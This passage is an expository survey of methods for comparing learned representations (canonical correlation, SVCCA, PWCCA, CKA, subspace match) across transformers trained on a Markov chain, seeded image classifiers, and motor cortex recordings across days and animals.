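Schiffman first posted the paper on 26 February 2026. The version for a workshop at ICML, a machine-learning conference, reports the Markov experiment without the null controls, which appear in the third version of the preprint. For these controls, Schiffman trained twelve networks on the same chain from independent seeds, giving 66 pairs, and computed canonical correlations between three-dimensional subspaces chosen in several ways.

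| Subspaces compared | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cores of the three original networks | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.927 to 0.958 |
| Random subspaces | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| ACE applied to untrained networks | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.45 |

The third correlation between trained cores was 0.95 in the larger set as well.

Untrained networks reach a first canonical correlation of 0.90, because they process the same tokens and almost any readout of the state retains some trace of the current token. Their mean over the three correlations is 0.71. Without the untrained control, a reader might take either number for substantial agreement.

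The third correlation separates the trained cores from both controls. In the noise model from the four-neuron example, a correlation equals 1/(1 + s), where s is the noise variance divided by the signal variance. A correlation of 0.95 therefore corresponds to noise variance of about 5 per cent of the signal variance. The noise is slightly larger than the signal for untrained networks and about five times as large for random subspaces. These figures are rough because the model assumes that the two networks' noise is independent, while position and earlier tokens can affect both networks in the same way. But they explain why the four-point argument holds well for the two strongest token signals and fails for the weakest. Other variation swamps the weakest signal unless the subspace excludes that variation.

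The ablations link each subspace to its own network's behavior, which no correlation can do. In the twelve-seed experiment, removing the first three ACE directions reduced accuracy to between 0.24 and 0.27 in every network. Of the subspaces Schiffman compared, only those from ACE and principal component analysis passed both ablations.

Schiffman also ran CCA on the full 64-dimensional states of different networks and selected the three most correlated directions. Keeping only these directions did not preserve the accuracy, and removing them did not destroy it. This can happen because CCA does not account for how strongly a direction varies or whether the network uses it. If both networks weakly encode position in the sequence, for example, its correlation can exceed that of the token signal. Finding the core first and correlating afterwards, as Schiffman did for the original three networks,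 avoids the problem.

ACE and principal component analysis found almost the same subspace, with an overlap above 0.99, although principal component analysis never uses the outputs. The result therefore does not depend on the details of ACE. But the task is also a weak test of ACE, because the directions with the most variance happen to be the ones that matter. Schiffman expects this match on simple tasks but argues that it will often fail to hold in larger models.

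### The chain's eigenvalues

Any quantity that depends only on the current token and averages zero is a combination of three patterns:

| Token | p | q | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Patterns p and q place the tokens around a circle, while r alternates between 1 and −1 from each token to the next. If r is 1 now, it will be 1 at the next step with probability 0.75 and −1 with probability 0.25, so its expected value is 0.5. One step of the chain therefore halves r on average, so 0.5 is an eigenvalue of the transition matrix (a factor by which the matrix scales a particular pattern). In the plane of p and q, one step rotates the expected position by about 18° and multiplies its distance from the centre by 0.79. This rotation and shrinkage correspond to the pair of complex eigenvalues 0.75 ± 0.25i. The fourth eigenvalue is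 1 and belongs to the constant pattern, which centring removes.

Eigenvalues do not depend on the basis, so one can compare them between networks without aligning the bases. Schiffman computed the core coordinates zₜ = Qᵀhₜ at each position t, where hₜ is the centred state. He then fitted a 3-by-3 matrix A by least squares so that zₜ₊₁ ≈ Azₜ. The eigenvalues of A were as follows.

| | Complex pair | Real eigenvalue |
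|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.75 ± 0.25i | 0.50 |
| Core 1 | 0.75 ± 0.25i | 0.51 |
| Core 2 | 0.75 ± 0.25i | 0.49 |
| Core 3 | 0.75 ± 0.25i | 0.48 |

Schiffman describes the recovered spectra as identical in the abstract. The complex pair matches to two decimals, and the real eigenvalue is within 4 per cent. The fits explain over 98 per cent as much variance as an oracle given the transition probabilities. Because the chain is random, Schiffman's formula gives only 0.5 for the oracle. The fitted matrices therefore explain about half of the variance, and no predictor could do much better.

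The real eigenvalue belongs to r, which we can expect to be the weakest of the three patterns. If a network gives the possible transitions their correct probabilities and each impossible one a probability of about 0.001, the logit of any one output token is a combination of the patterns in which the coefficients of p and q have a magnitude of roughly 3 and that of r is log(3)/4, or about 0.27. Further training moves the probabilities of the impossible transitions towards zero, which increases the magnitude of the coefficients of p and q but doesn't change that of r. The same amount of stray variation would then distort r more than p or q. This could explain both the low third correlation and the slight error in the real eigenvalue, though confirming it would require checking which pattern the third pair of readouts follows.

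Ablating r would leave this idealised network still ranking the current token first and scoring 0.75, but would lower its odds of staying against moving from 3 to 1 to about 1.7 to 1. If the third canonical correlation does track r, it measures something that the core-only accuracy misses.

Schiffman concludes from the eigenvalues that the cores represent the chain's transition dynamics, up to a change of coordinates. The eigenvalues also fit a weaker conclusion, that the core coordinates are an invertible linear function of p, q and r. In that case A equals the chain's own matrix for these patterns, written in another basis, so the eigenvalues must match. A one-layer transformer computes its final state at each position from the tokens, including the one the chain has just supplied, and not from its final state at the previous position. The fitted A therefore describes how the data change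 from token to token, in the core's coordinates, and a network that had only learned to repeat its input could yield the same eigenvalues. The eigenvalues are good evidence that the core records all three patterns cleanly. Comparing the network's predicted probabilities with the rows of T could settle whether it has learned the transition probabilities.

### Degeneracy and minimal realizations

Schiffman borrows the word "degeneracy" from biology, where Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally used it for structurally different elements that perform the same function. For example, several three-letter codons in the genetic code specify the same amino acid. Schiffman compares degeneracy with system drift in evolution, in which a gene network's wiring changes over generations while its function stays the same. Training does not uniquely determine the transformers' weights, so it does not uniquely determine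 the core's coordinates either. Principal component analysis with equal variances is degenerate in a different way, because the subspace is fixed and only the basis within it is undetermined.

The biological sense requires the structures to be really different, and the Markov experiment does not show that they are. Renumbering one network's neurons would also produce weights with a cosine near zero and cores with chance overlap, but few people would call the result a different mechanism. Testing for a real difference would require aligning the networks as well as possible and then measuring how much of the difference in weights remained.

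Control theory has an exact account of which differences are superficial, and Schiffman models ACE on it. Consider a linear system with internal state x, input u and output y:

dx/dt = Ax + Bu,  y = Lx.

The function Le^{At}B is the system's response to a brief pulse at the input, and it fully determines how the output depends on the input when the system starts at rest. Replacing the state x by Sx, for any invertible matrix S, changes the three matrices to SAS⁻¹, SB and LS⁻¹. The factors of S cancel in the response, so no experiment on inputs and outputs can distinguish the two systems. A set of matrices that produces a given response is called a realization of it, and a minimal realization has the fewest state dimensions. Rudolf Kalman showed in the 1960s that any two minimal realizations of the same response differ only by such an S. Their A matrices therefore have the same eigenvalues,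 which is why Schiffman compares eigenvalues.

A larger realization can also contain parts of the state that the input never reaches or that never affect the output. Balanced truncation, which Bruce Moore introduced in 1981, removes these parts, along with directions that the input drives only weakly or that barely affect the output. ACE applies the idea to a trained network, replacing the input's influence with the variance of the activations and the effect on the output with the gradients of the logits.

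Kalman's theorem does not cover transformers, which are nonlinear, so two networks with the same behaviour are not guaranteed to have cores related by an invertible linear map. On the Markov chain, the canonical correlations show that such a map exists to a good approximation. On modular addition, however, Schiffman found that networks with perfect accuracy used different sets of rotations, and no change of coordinates can turn one set into another.

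## Image classifiers trained from different random starts

With only four tokens, two networks can't differ much, but image classifiers process thousands of distinct inputs. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have asked whether two classifiers that differ only in their random seed learn the same representation. Answers published between 2015 and 2021 ranged from close agreement to almost none. The studies used similar kinds of networks, and much of the disagreement came from how they measured similarity.

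Many of the experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels. In one of the first comparisons, *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues paired neurons from independently trained networks one to one, and also looked for groups of neurons in one network that predict those in another. Some features, but not all, appeared reliably in several networks. Groups of neurons spanned low-dimensional subspaces that several networks had in common, but the individual neurons, which serve as the basis vectors, differed.

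### SVCCA and projection-weighted CCA

If the basis differs and the subspace does not, it makes sense to compare subspaces. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, treated each neuron as the list of its responses over a dataset and each layer as the span of those lists, which is the column space of the activation matrix. Their method, singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), has two steps:

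1. Take the singular value decomposition of each activation matrix and keep the leading directions, enough to explain 99 per cent of the variance.
2. Run CCA on the remaining directions and average the canonical correlations, dividing by the number of directions in the smaller set.

Raghu and colleagues justify the first step with an example. Suppose subspace A has 50 dimensions, while B and C have 200 each and both contain A. The other 150 dimensions of B are noise, while those of C carry useful information. CCA gives 50 correlations of 1 whether A is compared with B or with C, so it misses an important difference between B and C.

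If the noise in B is weak, the first step removes it and leaves 50 dimensions, while C keeps all 200. The average doesn't reflect this difference, because A is the smaller set in both pairs and the average is still 1 for each. The first step works only if useful directions have more variance than noise.

Raghu and colleagues applied SVCCA to two convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds, then restricted one layer to the leading directions. In a fully connected layer of 512 neurons, the first 25 directions gave nearly the same accuracy as the whole layer. The directions Schiffman selected with CCA on the Markov chain failed the same test, probably because Schiffman had not removed the weak directions first.

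They also trained two networks on a toy regression task. The most active neurons looked quite different, but the leading SVCCA directions were almost identical up to sign. This is less surprising given that the task's input was a single number. Smooth functions of one variable are easy to build from one another, so untrained networks might well have matched too.

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, replaced the cut-off with a weighted average called projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA):

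PWCCA = Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ,  αᵢ = Σⱼ |hᵢᵀxⱼ|.

Here ρᵢ is the i-th canonical correlation, hᵢ is the first network's matching readout scaled to length one, and xⱼ lists the responses of neuron j in that network. A readout gets a large weight if it accounts for much of the neurons' responses.

For example, suppose ten neurons have uncorrelated responses, with a standard deviation of 9 for neuron 1 and 1 for each of the others. Each neuron is its own canonical readout, with a correlation of 1 for neuron 1 and 0.1 for the rest. The plain mean of the correlations is 0.19, but PWCCA is (9 × 1 + 9 × 0.1)/18, or 0.55. Kornblith and colleagues showed that squaring both the dot products and the correlations turns PWCCA into the share of the first network's variance that a linear regression on the second explains, which is 0.90 here.

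### Subspace match

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, asked which neurons in one network have a counterpart in the other, where a counterpart could be a combination of several neurons. Their measure, subspace match, also uses lists of responses, so it compares column spaces in the space of inputs rather than directions in neuron coordinates.

Two sets of neurons, one from each network, match with tolerance ε if every neuron's list of responses lies within a relative distance ε of the span of the other set. With ε = 0, the two sets must have exactly the same span. The union of two matches is also a match, so there is a single largest one. A simple procedure finds it by starting with all the neurons in both layers, removing any that are not within the tolerance of the span of the other layer's remaining neurons, and repeating until there are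 none left to remove. The similarity is the fraction of neurons that remain.

Wang and colleagues trained five networks for each of several designs on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger image collection, and compared them in pairs. Similarity was very low in most convolutional layers and almost zero in those of deep networks. It was sometimes higher near the input and the output, which they attributed to the networks sharing images and correct labels. Even there, they found few small groups of neurons that matched. They left open whether the networks had learned different representations or subspace match was a poor measure.

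The measure is suspect because it applies a pass-or-fail rule to every neuron, so a small change in the tolerance ε can change the result completely. Suppose the best linear prediction of each neuron from the other network captures 80 per cent of its squared length. The relative distance is then √0.2, or about 0.45. The similarity is 0 with ε = 0.4, because every neuron fails, and 1 with ε = 0.5, because every neuron passes.

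Johnson (2019), in *Subspace Match Probably Does Not Accurately Assess the Similarity of Learned Representations*, objected that two networks can have identical outputs but no match in a hidden layer. The paper's worked example contains a minor error, because the second network outputs (1, 1) on the first input where the argument requires (0, 0). The objection is still correct, as another small example shows.

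Suppose two networks each have two hidden ReLU neurons, which output zero when their input is negative. On an input x, the first network computes max(0, x) and max(0, −x) and outputs their difference, x. The second computes max(0, x + 1) and max(0, 1 − x) and outputs half their difference, which is also x when x is between −1 and 1.

| Input x | Network 1, hidden neurons | Network 2, hidden neurons | Output of both |
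|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0, 1 | 0, 2 | −1 |
| 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1 |

No hidden neuron in either network is a linear combination of the other network's neurons, so the similarity is 0 for any tolerance below about 0.45. The two spans still share one line, the multiples of the response pattern (−1, 0, 1), which is the only pattern the output layer uses. Subspace match doesn't detect this overlap because it counts a neuron only if the other network's neurons can reproduce its whole response to within the tolerance.

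Johnson also argues that two hidden layers with no match can span isomorphic subspaces and so should count as the same. This standard is too loose, because any two subspaces of equal dimension are isomorphic. Any two layers of equal rank would therefore count as the same, whatever they had learned.

### When a score cannot distinguish networks

CCA gives the same score after any invertible linear map of a layer's activations. Kornblith and colleagues proved that a score with this property can't distinguish between full-rank representations once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are input examples. The property still seems desirable in one respect, since the next layer could undo such a map by adjusting its weights.

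Let X and Y be activation matrices with n rows and p columns, both of rank n, which requires p ≥ n. If a score s satisfies s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) for every invertible A and every Z, then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every Z.

To prove this, add p − n rows to X that are linearly independent and orthogonal to the existing rows. The resulting matrix X′ is square and has full rank, so it is invertible. Extend Y to Y′ in the same way. The matrix A = X′⁻¹Y′ is invertible and X′A = Y′. The first n rows of this equation give XA = Y, so s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z).

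The score against Z is the same whether Y comes from a trained network, an untrained network or a random number generator, so it cannot reflect anything the first network has learned. With centred data, the same argument applies once there are n − 1 neurons.

Three images and two neurons are enough to illustrate the problem. The activations below are invented and already centred.

| Image | Network A | Network B |
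|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1, 0.1 | 1, 0.1 |
| Dog | 1, −0.1 | −2, 0 |
| Truck | −2, 0 | 1, −0.1 |

Network A places the cat and the dog 0.2 apart and the truck about 3 away from both. Network B places the cat next to the truck and the dog far away. Most people would say that the two networks have organised the images differently, but

```
X A = Y   with   A = [ −0.5   0.05 ]
                     [ 15     0.5  ]
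```

so both canonical correlations are 1. The 15 shows how this happens. To reproduce network B, the map has to amplify a faint difference between the cat and the dog in network A until it dominates.

Whether real classifiers are in this regime depends partly on what counts as a neuron. A convolutional layer applies the same filters at every position of an image. If each filter at each position counts as a neuron, a layer with 16 filters and 32 by 32 positions has 16,384 neurons. This is more than the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set, so CCA is completely saturated if both layers have full rank. If only the filters count, the layer has 16 neurons with more than ten million responses each, because every position of every image is now an input. Raghu and colleagues recommend counting only filters when comparing the same layer in two networks, because positions in the two layers correspond,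 and counting every position when comparing different layers.

### Centred kernel alignment

Whitening discards the sizes of the principal components, so Kornblith and colleagues propose centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score that keeps them. CKA is invariant to rotation and overall scale but not to every invertible map. It starts by comparing the inputs with one another within each network.

For centred activations X, the n-by-n matrix XXᵀ contains the dot product between the activations of every pair of inputs. It summarises which inputs the network treats alike. Linear CKA is the cosine between the two networks' matrices, treating each as one long list of numbers:

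CKA = tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Rotating the activations leaves XXᵀ unchanged, because XR(XR)ᵀ = XRRᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ for any rotation R. The kernel in the name is the function that compares two inputs. It is the dot product here, but other choices are possible, such as one that falls off with distance.

CKA is closely related to CCA. Let u₁, u₂ and so on be the response patterns of the first network's principal components, scaled to length one, and let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be the sums of squares along them. Let w and μ be the same quantities for the second network. Then

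CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ(uᵢᵀwⱼ)² / √(Σᵢλᵢ² · Σⱼμⱼ²).

If every λ and μ is 1 and the two layers have the same rank, CKA equals the mean squared canonical correlation. CKA therefore compares the same patterns as CCA, but weights them by their variance.

For the three images, CKA is 0.26, but both canonical correlations are 1. In the earlier example with four neurons and two variables, CKA is 0.72 because network B stretches one combination of the variables and shrinks another.

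### Matching layers across networks

Kornblith and colleagues compared similarity measures on ten small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds. With each measure, they found the most similar layer in one network to each layer in another, and counted how often the two were at the same depth. There were nine layers to choose from, so random guessing would be right about 11 per cent of the time.

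| Measure | Correct layer found |
|---|---|
| Mean canonical correlation | 1.4% |
| Mean squared canonical correlation | 10.6% |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |

They tried other cut-offs for SVCCA, but none revealed the order of the layers.

The mean canonical correlation did much worse than guessing, so something must have biased it towards the wrong layers, possibly the layer widths. If two layers of unrelated noise have p₁ and p₂ neurons, with p₁ the smaller, their average squared canonical correlation across n images is p₂/(n − 1), by the same argument as for layers of equal width. Counting every position, the first layers of these networks have 16,384 neurons and the last has 64. Over 50,000 training images, a noise layer as wide as the last layer would have an average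 squared correlation of 0.33 with one as wide as the first, but only 0.001 with one of its own width. Real activations are not noise, but a similar bias would favour the widest layers regardless of what the networks had learned.

The results for transformers fit this explanation. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on ten translation models in which all layers have the same width, using activations for 75,804 tokens, and every measure did far better than chance. On the outputs of the attention and feed-forward operations, PWCCA identified the corresponding layer 96.1 per cent of the time, the mean canonical correlation 94.9 per cent and linear CKA 86.0 per cent. On the outputs of a scaling operation elsewhere in the network, linear CKA was right 95.6 per cent of the time and the mean canonical correlation 85.3 per cent. CKA's large advantage over the mean canonical correlation on image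 classifiers therefore does not hold in general.

The test is also partly circular, because it relies on the assumption that layers at the same depth should be the most similar. That assumption is plausible, but it doesn't establish how similar the layers are, so a measure could find the right layer every time with a top score of 0.2.

Kornblith and colleagues also found that CKA similarity between networks with different seeds rose with layer width and approached 1 in the widest networks. Early layers were similar even between networks trained on CIFAR-10 and networks trained on CIFAR-100, a related collection with 100 classes, while similarity to untrained networks was much lower. In the last layer before the output, the networks shared the patterns with the most variance, which numbered about ten, the same as the number of classes in CIFAR-10. This suggests that classifiers with different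 seeds represent the main differences between images similarly, but CKA gives little weight to finer differences.

### Sensitivity and specificity

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) tested similarity measures for this weakness. They reasoned that a good measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do (sensitivity) and ignore changes that do not (specificity). They tested PWCCA, CKA and the orthogonal Procrustes distance, which is the squared difference that remains between two sets of activations after one is rotated to match the other as closely as possible.

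To test specificity, they compared pairs of 12-layer BERT language models trained from different seeds. PWCCA failed because it gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two models than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model, so changing the seed had more effect than even a large change in depth. CKA did better, placing a model's seventh layer closer to the other model's seventh layer than to its own layers 4 and 10. The Procrustes distance separated layers once they were four or five apart.

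To test sensitivity, they deleted principal components from the last layer of a BERT model, starting with the smallest. After each deletion, they trained a linear classifier on the remaining activations to judge whether a sentence was positive or negative. The classifier was right 80 per cent of the time with nothing deleted, against 50 per cent for guessing. They then asked how many components they could delete before the layer was further from the original than the same layers of two models trained from different seeds were from each other.

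| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Classifier accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA misses most of the loss because its formula squares the variances. If X̂ keeps only the k largest components of X, the CKA between them is

√((λ₁² + … + λₖ²)/(λ₁² + … + λₚ²)).

Suppose that a layer has 768 components, as BERT's layers do, and that the variance of component i is proportional to 1/i. Deleting all but the first ten components removes 59 per cent of the variance, but the CKA between the original and reduced layers is still 0.97. Two networks trained from different seeds can therefore have a high CKA and still differ greatly in their later components, which can matter to a later classifier.

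Both tests depend on intuitions about what should count as a difference, and Ding and colleagues point out that the first intuition is not quite right, because some seeds produce better layers than others. They therefore built a larger benchmark of 30,480 examples. For each set of networks, they took the most accurate one as a reference and checked whether networks farther from it also differed more from it in accuracy. CCA and CKA again had weaknesses on the parts of the benchmark that varied depth and deleted components, while the Procrustes distance did consistently well.

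Their benchmark also included accuracy on data unlike the training data, which sometimes varies greatly with the seed. Some measures could partly predict these differences from activations on ordinary data, but on one set of networks no measure did significantly better than chance. Two classifiers can have similar outputs and high similarity scores on familiar images and still behave differently on unfamiliar ones.

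### Shuffled inputs as a null control

These scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. A permutation null gives one by recomputing the score after shuffling the rows of Y, so that each row of X is paired with the activation for an arbitrary other input. For CKA, the average score over all shuffles has an exact formula.

Averaging YYᵀ over all orders of the inputs must treat every input alike, and its rows must still add up to zero because Y is centred. The only matrices with both properties are multiples of the projector that removes the mean. That projector has trace n − 1, so the multiple is tr(YYᵀ)/(n − 1), and the average of tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) is tr(XXᵀ)tr(YYᵀ)/(n − 1). Shuffling does not change the denominator of CKA, so

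average shuffled CKA = √(D_X D_Y)/(n − 1),  D = (Σᵢλᵢ)²/Σᵢλᵢ².

The number D, often called the participation ratio, is an effective number of dimensions. It equals k if k components share the variance equally and is close to 1 if one component dominates. The same argument gives a chance level of p₂/(n − 1) for the mean squared canonical correlation, where p₂ is the larger of the two ranks. CCA has a higher chance level than CKA when a layer has many weak directions, because each weak direction counts as a full dimension in CCA.

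In the example with three images, D is about 1 in both networks, so shuffled CKA averages 0.50. The observed CKA of 0.26 is lower, so it is not evidence of similarity. CCA gives 1 for every shuffle, so a researcher who ran the shuffles would notice that it is saturated.

CKA can also have a high baseline. If two unrelated layers contain only independent noise and each has as many neurons as there are inputs, each has a D of about n/2, and the CKA between them is about 0.5. Trained layers usually concentrate their variance in fewer directions, which lowers the baseline, but using a small set of images can raise it again.

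Two untrained networks would usually score above the shuffles too, so a claim about learning needs untrained networks as a second baseline, as with the Markov chain.

### Too few neurons

These scores rise when there are too few inputs and can fall when there are too few neurons. Having too few neurons is rarely a problem with artificial networks, where researchers can read out every neuron, but it is common when they compare a classifier with a brain. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025) analysed this problem in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, using random-matrix theory and treating the recorded neurons as random combinations of a much larger population.

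The principal response patterns of a small sample differ from those of the population. A pattern with a lot of variance changes little, but a weaker one mixes with others of similar variance until it has almost no overlap with the original, an effect called delocalization. In the simplest case, one strong pattern stands out against a uniform background. The sample's leading pattern overlaps substantially with the true one if the true pattern's variance is above a sharp threshold, which depends on the ratio of inputs to recorded neurons. Below that threshold, the squared overlap falls to the order of 1/n.

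The effect on CKA is easy to estimate by comparing a population with a random sample of N neurons from itself. On average, sampling leaves the numerator of CKA unchanged and increases the denominator, which gives approximately

CKA ≈ 1/√(1 + (D + 1)/N).

With D = 10, this value is 0.95 for 100 neurons and 0.80 for 20, even though both sets of activity come from the same network. Kang and colleagues measured this kind of decline in ResNet18, an image classifier, by comparing a layer's activations on CIFAR-10 images with random projections of those activations.

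Plain CCA would not decline in this comparison, because every sampled neuron is a linear function of the population and all N canonical correlations are therefore 1. Kang and colleagues use the name CCA for a version of SVCCA that keeps the ten largest components on each side. Its score falls because the sample's ten largest components no longer match the population's.

Sampling neurons can also reverse the ranking of two models. In a simulation with 200 inputs and 30 recorded neurons, Kang and colleagues made one model agree with a simulated brain on the brain's first three principal patterns and a second model agree on the next three. The second model had the higher SVCCA score on the full population. But the patterns it shared with the brain had less variance, so sampling degraded them more. The first model scored higher in the sample, and a researcher with only the recordings would have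 chosen the wrong model.

They propose a correction that assumes the population's variances follow a power law, with the variance of component i proportional to a fixed negative power of i. The method estimates the exponent from the recorded neurons, calculates how much each pattern should have mixed with the others, and searches for the population overlaps that best explain the observed ones. In simulated populations whose true similarity was 1, it gave estimates close to 1 from about 20 neurons. This leaves open whether it would overestimate a lower similarity.

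Kang and colleagues then applied the correction to recordings from V2, an area of the primate visual cortex, using 20 of the 103 recorded neurons. The correction raised the similarity to V2 of every model they compared, and some models changed rank. Nobody knows the true similarity for the full population of V2 neurons, so the higher estimates depend on the power-law assumption. The simulated reversal does not depend on the correction, and it is enough reason to distrust a ranking of models based on a few dozen neurons.

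## Motor cortex recordings across days and animals

Neuroscientists who record from the brain over long periods often cannot match neurons from one recording to another. A typical implant is an array of 96 electrodes that stays in the cortex for months or years. Each electrode detects spikes from nearby neurons, but which neurons it detects changes over time, so electrode 5 may pick up one neuron in March and another in April. Recordings from two different animals have no neurons in common. Computing raw overlap between two such recordings would therefore compare axes that do not correspond.

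Between 2018 and 2023, overlapping groups of researchers published three motor cortex studies that used CCA instead. They smoothed the firing rates and then, as in SVCCA, kept the leading principal components of each recording and ran CCA on the activity along them, which they call latent activity. Each row of data is one moment in a trial, such as 90 milliseconds after the start of a leftward reach.

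A linear method is reasonable if each neuron's activity is a weighted sum of a few signals that drive the whole population. Without noise, any two large enough samples of neurons would then have canonical correlations of 1, as in the four-neuron example.

### Several tasks with the same neurons

In *Cortical population activity within a preserved neural manifold underlies multiple motor behaviors*, Gallego, Perich and colleagues (2018) recorded from the hand area of the primary motor cortex (M1) in three monkeys. In each session, a monkey performed either several wrist tasks, such as controlling a cursor's position with wrist torque or moving the wrist against an elastic load, or two grasping tasks. The electrodes recorded the same 45 to 91 units throughout a session (a unit is one neuron, or a few that the electrode cannot separate), which made it possible to compare both the directions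 and the activity across tasks.

Individual units behaved differently from task to task, with a mean correlation of 0.15 between wrist tasks and 0.11 between grasping tasks. The subspaces were much more alike. Gallego and colleagues kept 12 dimensions per task, which held 73 per cent of the variance, and the three smallest principal angles between tasks averaged 8.4°, 11.3° and 15.1°. The smallest angle between two random 12-dimensional subspaces of a 66-dimensional space would be around 40°, according to random-matrix theory. For their baseline, they used surrogate data that preserved the covariance over time and across targets but not across neurons. Only one in a thousand surrogate pairs had a smallest angle below about 31°.

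Principal angles contain no information about time. Shuffling one task's time points would destroy the canonical correlations but leave that task's subspace, and so every angle, unchanged. Gallego and colleagues therefore also ran CCA on the latent activity, using 700-millisecond windows for the wrist tasks and one-second windows for the grasping tasks. As a ceiling, they randomly split the trials of a single task in half and took the 99.9th percentile of the canonical correlations between the halves. As a control, they shuffled one task's latent activity in time and smoothed it again.

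The leading canonical correlations between tasks were considerably higher for motor cortex activity than for the corresponding recordings of muscle activity. Gallego and colleagues conclude that similar muscle commands do not explain the similarity in the cortex. The comparison somewhat favours the cortex, because CCA was applied to 12 dimensions of cortical activity but only 5 to 12 muscles, and more dimensions allow higher correlations by chance.

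The two scores can also disagree within one set of neurons. *Progressively shifting patterns of co-modulation among premotor cortex neurons* (2025) describes premotor neurons whose activity passes through distinct subspaces when a monkey performs an action and when it watches one, but the signals in those subspaces are dynamically similar. The Markov-chain transformers showed the same pattern of low overlap and high correlation, but here it is clear which axes match because the neurons are the same.

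### The same task for up to two years

*Long-term stability of cortical population dynamics underlying consistent behavior* (Gallego, Perich and colleagues, 2020) studies a task that stays the same while the recorded neurons change. Six monkeys moved a handle from a central position to one of several targets, usually eight, in sessions spread over about three weeks to two years. Their hand velocities were consistent between days, with an average correlation above 0.77. Gallego and colleagues recorded from arrays in three areas and kept 10 dimensions for M1, 15 for the dorsal premotor cortex, which helps to plan movements, and 8 for area 2 of the somatosensory cortex, which receives feedback from the limb.

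The score for each pair of days was the mean of the four largest canonical correlations. This was then divided by a within-day ceiling, the average score between random halves of one day's trials. For M1 in one monkey, the normalised score was 0.38 before alignment and 0.93 after it. Results were similar for the other M1 implants and for M1 subspaces of 6 to 12 dimensions.

The figure before alignment is the correlation between principal components of the same rank on different days (first with first, second with second, and so on), not a raw overlap. Components with similar variance are unstable, so this figure could be low even if the same neurons carried the same signals. The gap between 0.38 and 0.93 therefore reflects the choice of basis rather than a change in the brain.

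CCA also cannot distinguish a change in which neurons the electrodes detect from a change in the neurons themselves. Gallego and colleagues acknowledge that it would also compensate for a linear change in the underlying activity. Studies that try to follow individual neurons disagree about how stable they are. *Automated long-term recording and analysis of neural activity in behaving animals* (2017) points out that intermittent recordings may fail to track the same neurons. *Conserved role of primary motor cortex in the control of prehension* (2026) followed individual M1 neurons in mice for more than a month and found very stable activity once the animals had mastered a task. This suggests that much of the change in electrode recordings could come from changes in which neurons are detected, at least for well-practised movements.

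### Different animals

Safaie, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour*, applied the same method to pairs of animals. They compared 21 sessions from three monkeys on the eight-target task, which gave 126 pairs of sessions from different monkeys. They kept ten dimensions, which accounted for about 60 per cent of the variance. After alignment, the correlations between monkeys were nearly as high as those between two sets of trials from a single session.

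Safaie and colleagues used a lower bound as their baseline instead of an unaligned correlation. They computed it by applying CCA to randomly chosen stretches of each recording, with the targets shuffled. The correlations between monkeys were far above this bound. The method also worked with as few as about 20 neurons, even though the weaker components are less clear in a small sample.

The analysis was repeated on four mice that reached for a joystick in one of two positions, with recordings from M1 and the dorsolateral striatum, a deeper structure that does not project directly to the spinal cord. Latent activity in both regions was similar across mice, but less similar than across monkeys. The mice also moved less consistently than the monkeys, and pairs of sessions with more similar movements tended to have higher canonical correlations.

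The ratios to the ceiling are not directly comparable across the three studies, because each study defines the ceiling differently.

| Study | What changes | Same neurons? | Dimensions kept | Within-session ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallego and colleagues, 2018 | Task | Yes | 12 | 99.9th percentile of random splits |
| Gallego and colleagues, 2020 | Day | Mostly no | 8 to 15 | Mean of random splits |
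| Safaie and colleagues, 2023 | Animal | No | 10 | 99th percentile of random splits |

A high percentile sets a higher ceiling than a mean does, so the same canonical correlation would give a lower ratio in 2023 than in 2020.

### Decoders that transfer

A movement decoder uses neural activity to predict what the hand does. If a decoder trained on one day works on another day's aligned activity, the shared signals include those that matter for movement. High canonical correlations alone do not guarantee this, because CCA can pick out signals irrelevant to the task, as it did in Schiffman's control experiments.

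In the 2020 study, Gallego and colleagues trained linear decoders of hand velocity on one day's latent activity and tested them on later days. After alignment, these decoders were almost as accurate as decoders trained and tested on the same day, even after two years. Decoders that used the recorded units directly got much worse. For the premotor cortex, Gallego and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the target from activity that mostly preceded the movement. In one example, where chance accuracy was 12.5 per cent, the classifier's accuracy was 73 per cent on the day it was trained, 54 per cent on another day after alignment, and 23 per cent on another day using the recorded units.

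Safaie and colleagues did the same between animals, using recurrent networks to predict the hand's path. Decoders trained on one monkey and tested on another approached the accuracy of decoders trained and tested on the same monkey, though a significant gap remained. Transfer between mice was worse. The 2018 study has no equivalent test, because its muscle decoders were trained on all the wrist tasks together.

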